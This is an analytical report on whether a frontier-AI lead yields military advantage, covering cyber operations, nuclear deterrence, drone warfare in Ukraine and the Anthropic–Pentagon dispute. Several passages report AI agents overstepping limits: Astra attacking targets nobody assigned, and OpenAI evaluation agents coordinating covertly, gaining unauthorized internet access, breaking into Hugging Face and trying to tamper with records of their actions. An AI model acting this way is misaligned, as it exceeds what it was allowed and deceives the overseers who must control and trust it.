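Cyber operations are the route with the most evidence, which isn't surprising because AI models already work on computers. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Axios, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. The rating is OpenAI's own assessment of what the model might be able to do, not a record of what it has done to a defended military network.

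Britain's AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models attacked targets outside the assignment without being asked to. The test is therefore evidence of both growing ability and poor control.

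All of this happened in simulation. In AISI's simulated corporate networks, nobody was watching for intruders, cutting off infected machines or restoring systems from backups. A simulation also ends when the model reaches its goal, but in a war the attacker needs to keep the target disabled long enough to matter while the defender works to restore it.

Some of the ability does carry over to real networks. Chan and colleagues describe how, during a 2026 cyber evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained private information. But a commercial website is much easier to reach than an air-defence network, and stealing information is easier than disabling a system at a chosen moment.

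Defenders will also have better models. Chan and colleagues suggest that in mostly digital fields such as cyber security, threats and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. In an early example of defensive use, the Firefox developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix security bugs.

That example also shows one difficulty in turning a lead into a weapon. Rival countries run much of the same commercial software. If the leader publishes a fix for a flaw, it protects its own hospitals and banks but also its rival's systems. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can attack, but its own networks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. A leader months ahead might quietly repair its most important government networks first, but it can't repair a whole economy's systems without the fix becoming known.

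A country with a frontier model would probably spy better than its rivals and disrupt more of their networks, which would be valuable in any war. There is no comparable evidence that it could shut down a major military for weeks. A shorter disruption helps mainly if the country has ships, aircraft and drones ready to take advantage of it.

### Intelligence and planning

Armed forces collect more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than their analysts can work through. A better model could search all of it for a few vehicles or an unusual pattern of radio traffic. A country that already has the satellites would need very little new hardware to do this.

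Better models might also plan further ahead. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes operations that contain traps, in which an attractive move turns out badly only after a certain number of further decisions. Suppose a change to an army's supply routes looks good for five steps and leads to disaster at the seventh. A staff that can reliably foresee eight steps can set this trap for an enemy who foresees only six. A small improvement in planning could therefore suddenly give one side a large advantage, once it can foresee enough steps to see how a typical trap ends.

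The same paper, which draws on interviews with senior national security figures, also suggests that AI might uncover some secrets without any spying. In an extreme case, a model that predicted human behaviour very well might roughly reconstruct what a cabinet had said in private. A good enough scientist or AI could also rediscover a clever use of physics in a weapon, working in a data centre where no foreign intelligence service would notice.

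The enemy will try to counter these advantages. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI could do more for deception than for surveillance. An AI that can recognise a missile launcher can also help to design a decoy. If Geist is right, AI acts as a "fog of war machine", and a commander with the best model may still not know which of two hundred trucks carries the missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same phrase for a weapon that would help the leader. Since decoys don't require a frontier model, deception seems more likely to help whichever side is hiding.

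Looking eight steps ahead is useful only if the model's information about the first step is accurate, and wartime reports about where units are and what condition they're in are often wrong. The traps Pruet and colleagues describe are plausible, but the example comes from theory, not from an exercise with real forces.

### Designing and building new weapons

AI research on weapons would go fastest where a computer can check the answer. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, give code-breaking as an example. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea for a new method a year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices a single AI attempt is a better buy than the human team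 even if it is a million times less likely to work. (The bargain disappears if the AI's chance is zero, and for the hardest problems it may well be.)

AI could also make simulations much faster. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that its developers report runs 45,000 times as fast as conventional methods, and they consider weather a fair stand-in for the simulations that modern weapons designers rely on. But as of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They take little comfort in this, because a country that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

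Military hardware changes slowly, even when science advances very fast. Construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had gone on its first patrol. They mean this as a warning to the submarines' owners, but the country with the new sensors would also face delays, because it would have to build, test and deploy them through a procurement system about as slow as the one that builds the submarines.

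Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most developed argument that AI could overcome this barrier. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His reason is that aerospace is largely office work. At two rocket companies he examined, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21% to 22%.

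These figures alone don't support a tenfold cut. Rocket production and launches account for the other 31% to 51% of spending, so even if AI did all the research and administration for free, the total cost would fall only to between a third and a half of what it is now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by 70% to 80%. Pimpale partly answers this by noting that component prices include office work too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Automating that office work would save more, but some of the money pays for physical tests, which don't become cheap because a model did the design. A three- to fivefold reduction seems more plausible.

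A country can build large numbers of simple weapons without a lead in frontier AI. Ukraine already makes eight million drones a year, according to Small Wars Journal. A superintelligent AI might design much better drones, but a rival with more factories could still build more drones.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. The most detailed reply to Aschenbrenner's nuclear claim comes from Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They see three ways AI could take away a second strike. It could help an attacker destroy every weapon before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Pimpale adds that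 the attacker must strike before the victim can launch on warning, and that the attacker's leaders must be willing to use nuclear weapons.

**Submarines** are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, modern submarines are nearly silent, and they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither detects the other. Pimpale thinks satellites could make them easier to find. Under some conditions, radar satellites can spot the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and in clear weather lasers might detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres. Either method gives only a temporary position, so an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine continuously. Winter-Levy replies that such drones have little endurance, can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and would be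 needed in enormous numbers, some in waters the defender patrols. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

The history is less comforting than that forecast, because a period of vulnerability can last for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once.

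**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because armies parade them in public and satellites have photographed them many times. If a model narrows the area where a launcher could be, the attacker needs fewer warheads to destroy everything there. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads, dummy vehicles, faster trucks and moving under cloud. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that these don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

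Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 60 only 55% of the time. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% against each. In practice, the chances would not be fully independent. A new sensor that works on one submarine may work on all of them, which helps the attacker, but a flaw in the sensor would also affect every target at once.

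**Missile defence.** An attacker doesn't need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike if it can intercept the ones that survive. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 95% of them would let ten through, and one that stopped 99% would let two through. There is no agreed number of warheads that is enough to deter an attack. A government fighting for its own survival might accept risks it would never take over a trade dispute or a distant island. But losing even two cities would be a worse disaster than most countries have ever suffered, and Winter-Levy thinks a single surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

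Cost is the other obstacle. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, for around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Pimpale argues that AI could make defence cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but if AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence becomes the better investment. That would require a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. If the price falls three- to fivefold, the interceptor still costs two to three times as much as the missile. A much richer country could pay that, but its rival can also add decoys, which are far cheaper than interceptors, or deliver weapons by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo for this purpose.

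**Command and communications.** Cyber operations would help an attacker most against command and communications, because delaying the order to retaliate might give the attacker time to find the remaining weapons. But American nuclear command runs through more than 150 separate systems, and other countries also maintain backups that use different software and frequencies, or no digital technology at all. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real networks, because the other side might notice the intrusion and take it for the start of a nuclear war. And cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead.

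Together, these obstacles make it unlikely that a lead of six to nine months would let a country disarm Russia or China. The satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build, and a rival could see many of them being deployed. A country could more plausibly do it after keeping a large lead for ten or fifteen years, particularly if the rival adapted as slowly as the Soviet Union did. The main exception would be a method that nobody has thought of yet. Lalwani and Winter-Levy allow for this, and say that a very fast acceleration of AI could change their conclusion.

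### How sure an attacker would have to be

A leader who considers a first strike has to weigh the chance that it fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. Striking pays only if the gain is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*.

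Suppose an attacker would lose 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the other side retaliated. With a 55% chance of preventing retaliation, the gain from success would have to exceed about 84 units to justify the attack. That threshold falls to about 12 units at 90% and 2 at 99%. Progress in finding submarines therefore matters a great deal even if it falls short of certainty, because a reckless government might accept odds that a cautious one would refuse.

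The paper finds no such restraint in a race to AGI, because it assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate every field, leaving the loser with no credible second strike. The difficulties with submarines and missile defence are reasons to doubt that assumption.

The leader's perception of the chance also matters in the formula. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. Nobody could have tested the complete operation beforehand. The more of the planning the AI had done by itself, the harder the plan would be to check.

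Rivals might also misjudge the odds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries can look at the same lead and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail could do dangerous things to save it. Horowitz (2026) finds that countries seem more likely to integrate AI in risky ways when they lack confidence in their second strike. A government that feared for its deterrent could also build more weapons. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more weapons.

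Automated retaliation is the most worrying of these responses. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the argument for it: if new weapons leave too little time to respond, a system like Dead Hand strengthens deterrence by making retaliation more certain. AI might also make early warning more accurate. The argument against it is that such a system could start a nuclear war by mistake, without a human decision. An attempt to gain a strategic monopoly could therefore make the leader less safe well before it succeeded.

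If deterrence holds, a lead in AI is still valuable, but what it can achieve is limited. Winter-Levy compares this with relations between the United States and Russia today. The American economy is about 15 times as large and its conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington can't simply dictate to Moscow on matters Moscow considers vital. The outcome of such disputes depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run a greater risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that AGI will either leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the AI race won't rule the world, or undermine it, which would put everyone in greater danger whoever wins.

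### Why armed forces change slowly

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect AI to affect armies as electricity did. Electricity changed communications, factories, lighting, ships and much else, whereas most theories of military innovation are about particular inventions, such as the aircraft carrier. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad, arrive late, and come largely through the civilian economy. These effects benefit countries with a strong industrial base in the technology more than countries with one outstanding laboratory.

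Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed also regarded adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The paper's emphasis on adoption is somewhat more credible because it comes from a company that sells frontier models.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. An AI that can do most office work could write the training manuals, convert old software and plan its own introduction, which might shorten the delay considerably. Militaries would still need exercises to teach soldiers when to trust a system, and officers willing to give up methods that have served them well.

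Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes a deeper objection. He argues that machines can observe, predict and shoot, but people still have to decide what a war is for and which risks are worth taking, just as they did in the Bronze Age. As prediction gets easier, armies will therefore depend more on people with good judgement. Lindsay thinks the chance of AGI in the coming years is close to zero, so his argument will be less convincing to anyone who thinks it is likelier. Part of the argument would hold even if AGI arrived, because a government whose superintelligent adviser knew exactly how to destroy a bridge would still have to decide whether it wanted the war that followed.

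Most wars also have limited aims. In a background essay for the Hoover Institution (2025), Chris Gibson attributes the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq partly to their enormous costs and partly to the limits that American leaders put on the use of force because they feared nuclear escalation. Better AI would not have removed that fear, but it might have reduced the costs, especially in American lives, and so allowed the United States to fight for longer or with more force. Some of the experts in the OpenAI paper worry that leaders who believe war has become riskless may start more wars. Lower costs would not guarantee success, however, since an occupying army can have perfect information about a village and still fail to persuade anyone there to support the government.

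Finally, Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much if it has to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. Regulations are the easiest of these constraints to suspend in a war, but a metal part still has to go through fatigue tests, and a new supplier still has to learn to make it.

### Systems that don't obey

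A state can use a lead in AI only if its AI follows instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being told to. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to cyber evaluations that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

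An army could not use a force like that with confidence, because it could not know whether the agents would stay on their assigned targets or report truthfully afterwards. In the AISI tests, Astra was more than four times as likely as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to complete an attack that nobody had requested. The difference may mostly reflect Astra's greater skill, since a weaker model can attempt the same attack and fail. If so, more capable models will do more damage when they exceed their instructions, unless developers improve their obedience as fast as their capability.

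Testing can use up part of a lead. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so the public waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model, or about a quarter of a six-month lead. Weapons would need stricter tests than a commercial product, and if a developer had to repeat them for every new model, its rival might catch up in the meantime.

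A government that felt threatened could skip some of the tests, as governments have done with other weapons in wartime. It would be most tempted to do this in cyber operations, because agents can start them with so little preparation. A loss of control could also do the most harm there. If an agent strayed from its assigned target into a nuclear power's command network during a crisis, that country would have minutes to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of a first strike.

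## What AI-enabled drones and targeting achieve in war

Armies already fight with AI that makes mistakes. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but could err. A battlefield error often wastes only one cheap drone, so an army can tolerate far more errors there than it could from an AI agent operating inside a nuclear-armed state's networks. A soldier interviewed for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler 2026), said that if something goes bad, his unit simply stops using it.

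### What AI does in a drone attack

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using a video link. People still do most of the flying, and AI helps at particular points.

| Stage | What the software does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searches satellite images and drone video for something worth attacking | Mostly on the ground, where a frontier model can help |
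| Getting there | Works out the drone's position without GPS, from motion sensors or by matching the camera's view to a map | Small models on board |
| Recognising the target | Picks out vehicles, guns or people in the video and sorts them into known types | Small models on board or beside the pilot |
| The last part of the flight | Keeps the drone on the chosen target after the radio link fails | Small models on board |
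| Coordinating several drones | Divides up targets and routes | On board, though a frontier model could plan the mission before launch |

An FPV drone tends to lose its link just before it hits, because hills and buildings block the signal near the ground and the enemy places jammers close to what it is protecting. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost.

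A drone that has lost its connection can't use a frontier model in a data centre, so whatever it needs in the last few seconds of an attack has to run on a processor that it can carry and power from its own battery. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia gets through grey-market suppliers. According to Steckler, the best object detectors perform about 30% worse on such small devices than in the laboratory, and models that can reason about a scene are far too slow to use in battle. A drone may therefore recognise a tank but not that it has already been destroyed. Larger aircraft can carry more computing hardware, and Steckler expects capable autonomy soon on the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside American fighters.

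Coordination is the least developed stage. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were remote-controlled and weren't working together. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of autonomous drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". The remark is more credible because the company would gain from claiming the opposite. Scharre expects swarms to change war more than today's drones have, but over decades. Better AI models might help most with coordination, because no commander could personally direct 10,000 aircraft.

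### Production and hit rates

Most production figures come from the countries at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, puts planned production of FPV drones alone at eight to nine million (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

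Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency, which rose to almost 3.7 times the level of a year earlier. That is a rise of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it covers purchases rather than everything the factories made.

Ukraine sends out roughly 9,000 drones a day by Steckler's figure, or about 3.3 million a year, which is a third of the production Zelensky claims. Recent growth, training, stockpiles and drones that fail before launch may account for much of the difference, but the number of drones produced is clearly higher than the number that attack anything.

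Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. The report also found that precision remained low, so a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it.

Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% by mid-2024 for the Lancet, a larger drone that circles until its operator finds a target. Outsiders can't verify this claim. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, also cites about 2,800 Lancet strikes that open-source trackers had documented by then. That count shows heavy use but can't confirm the hit rate, because the trackers depend largely on what the armies publish, and armies have little reason to publish misses.

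The share of all losses that drones cause is even harder to establish. Counts based on video overstate it because drones, unlike shells, film their own attacks. Several weapons may also contribute to one loss, as when a mine stops a tank and a drone destroys it an hour later.

Changes in tactics are better evidence of what drones do. Firsov says Russian assault groups could have dozens of men early in the war but now often have only a few. He is speaking for one side, but Scharre had also heard from people at the front that nobody can gather forces for an assault without drones seeing them.

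### A worked exchange ratio

An exchange ratio compares the value of what an attack destroys with what the attack costs. The calculation here uses a target value of $1 million, which is cautious because Ruzic says Lancet targets often cost several million. It uses $1,000 for an FPV drone, since most Ukrainian ones cost less, plus $300 for The Fourth Law's guidance module. The FPV hit rates are the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, and the Lancet's cost of $35,000 is the top of Ruzic's range. The assumption that one hit in five destroys the target is invented.

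| | FPV drone without AI | FPV drone with AI | Lancet at Russia's claimed rate | Lancet at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1,000 | $1,300 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Chance of a hit | 15% | 75% | 77.7% | 38.9% |
| Cost per hit | $6,700 | $1,700 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost per target destroyed | $33,000 | $8,700 | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| Value destroyed per dollar spent | $30 | $115 | $4.40 | $2.20 |

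The attacker comes out ahead in every column, even if Russia doubled the Lancet's true hit rate. (The Lancet is probably better than it looks here, because a heavier drone should destroy its target more often than one hit in five.)

The guidance module almost quadruples the return on an FPV drone, and it would be a good purchase even if the CSIS estimate were badly wrong. It adds 30%, or $300, to the price of a $1,000 drone, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15% to 19.5%. On a $500 drone, the rate would have to reach 24%.

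Good software can also greatly reduce the number of drones a military needs to manufacture. At a 15% hit rate, 9,000 drones a day produce 1,350 hits. At 75%, they produce 6,750. Getting that many hits without AI would take 45,000 drones a day, or more than 16 million a year. It would also take five times as many flights by pilots, who need about three months of training to become minimally effective.

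The calculation leaves out the pilots' pay, the reconnaissance drones that find the targets, and decoys. If half the hits land on plywood or inflatable copies, the value destroyed per dollar halves. A favourable ratio also doesn't guarantee victory, because a country with ten times its enemy's budget can lose $4 for every dollar the enemy spends and still outlast it.

### The argument of "The LLM Mirage"

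Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that small, specialised models matter more in war than frontier language models. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to build it. They think military advantage increasingly goes to whoever can destroy expensive equipment cheaply, which requires AI for narrow tasks such as recognising targets, combining data from several sensors and assessing damage.

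Gupta and Reddie's main example is Ukraine, which runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The models run on Jetson Orin processors, roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. An adversary can use AI less capable than America's best models to exploit the weaknesses of a force built around costly ships and aircraft.

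SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with a score of 99.3 out of 100. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Jammers can't break this link, so the drone doesn't need AI to withstand jamming.

Gupta and Reddie write about export controls, not how a country should divide its budget, and they say explicitly that computing power isn't irrelevant. Their case is weaker for cyber operations, which they also count as a military use of AI, because frontier models have been clearly better than smaller ones at finding and exploiting software flaws.

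There is also little evidence here about how frontier models could help to make the small ones that run on drones. A large model could label the images that train a drone's detector, or write its flight software. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI programme complained that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and large models are good at organising and labelling data. If they take over more of this work, the size of the model on a drone will be a poor guide to the computing power used to develop it.

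### General-purpose models in the war with Iran

The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides the best evidence so far on what general-purpose models add. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Maven relied mainly on computer vision for years before Palantir added language models. According to Steckler, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* cites BBC sources who said that Claude and other language models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders.

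The fivefold gain from a general-purpose model suggests that such models matter in war, but the older, specialised software made a larger proportional difference, at least tenfold.

The extra speed may not have been needed. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is about a third of the 1,000 a day that computer vision could already deliver. The opening days were probably much busier than the average, and planners want more candidates than they will strike. But over the whole campaign, the supply of aircraft and munitions probably limited the bombing more than the speed of analysis did.

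Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, claims a much larger saving. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At that rate, that person would have about 14 seconds per strike, so any careful human checking would have to happen elsewhere.

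Too little checking is dangerous. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to Steckler. Bloomberg reported that members of US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes this and thinks human error is the likely cause, though he defers to the investigation's final report. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part.

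An Iran-linked group also used Claude to locate American naval forces and draft targeting recommendations, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The group combined satellite images, ship and aircraft tracking data, and captions on public military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and informed the US government. CBS News doesn't report that any attack followed.

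The group found a frontier model useful for war, which supports Gupta and Reddie, but it didn't need advanced chips of its own to get one, which counts against them. A lead in models is therefore less exclusive than a lead in bombers, at least for models on public sale. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but a user can get around that with a foreign phone number and software that hides their location.

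Gupta and Reddie seem right about what happens on the drone but only partly right about headquarters, where frontier models already do much of the work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A country can have the world's best AI models and still be unable to use them as its government wishes. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) reports that Anthropic began working with Palantir on intelligence and defence in late 2024 and announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

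The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a California judge called one "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit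 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The appeals court accepted that a model's refusal to cooperate during an operation could cost lives, even if its developer meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved such refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

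In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The department was supposed to finish replacing Claude by the end of August, but the BBC's sources said it was still using Claude in operations against Iran around the end of September. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay shows how hard it can be to remove a model once it has been integrated. By then the department was rolling out frontier models tuned for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

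Sankar says models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, have replaced Claude without disrupting operations. If that is true, a modest lead in model quality matters little in this kind of work, because the Pentagon dropped the developer that now tops the Artificial Analysis index and noticed no loss. But Sankar has a commercial reason to call models interchangeable, since Palantir sells the platform that connects them. The government's willingness to exclude Anthropic doesn't prove they are interchangeable either, because that decision was about control rather than model quality.

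Wei and Shu recommend designing military systems so that the government can easily swap the commercial models in them. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits, keeps records and requires human approval. Their argument is conceptual, and they haven't tested such a system. The approach works only for a country with several good suppliers, such as the United States. A country with a single strong laboratory would have to accept that laboratory's terms, force it to cooperate, or use a foreign or open-weight model.

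### Jamming, countermeasures and munitions

Neither Ukraine nor Russia keeps a technical advantage for long. Jamming led both to adopt fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance for their drones. Ruzic writes that Russian engineers can field a modification within weeks of observing a new radar emission or heat signature. Both armies also hide from drones with smoke, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare". The CSIS hit rates are from early 2025, so they may be out of date.

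The US Switchblade drone, which costs roughly $100,000, performed poorly in Ukraine, partly because limited testing had left it unprepared for jamming and other electronic warfare. At that price, even with a 75% hit rate, the worked example would return $1.50 per dollar spent instead of $115.

Cheap drones depend heavily on China. Chinese models make up more than 80% of the world's commercial drone market, and Ukraine still needs Chinese parts. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler said a drone built in the United States would be "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit Chinese components in weapons. Drones haven't replaced older munitions, and Ukraine still fires thousands of air-defence missiles and millions of artillery shells a year.

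### The eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles facing the US military into eight groups:

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computing power that reliable autonomy needs |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone until 2025, although units were leaving the drones behind |
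| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds of drones |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industrial challenges | A Ukrainian drone maker pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of an American wage |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy took six years after the first flight to clear the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, for operations |
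| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 delayed an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

Better frontier models might help with technical problems, test design and paperwork, but they could do little about a congressional committee that wants to keep an old aircraft flying.

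Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But a country can't train a force or build a supply chain for motors and batteries as quickly as it can waive a rule, so those changes might come too late. Steckler would keep some barriers, particularly testing and human authority over the use of force, because soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust.

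His evidence comes largely from interviews, case studies and his own service. It shows convincingly that the barriers exist but doesn't measure how much delay each one causes. One exception is the LUCAS attack drone, which a small American company copied from Iran's Shahed. It was used in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract.

Software also seems to spread more easily than hardware. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Still, Maven has been in development since 2017, so this success took nine years.

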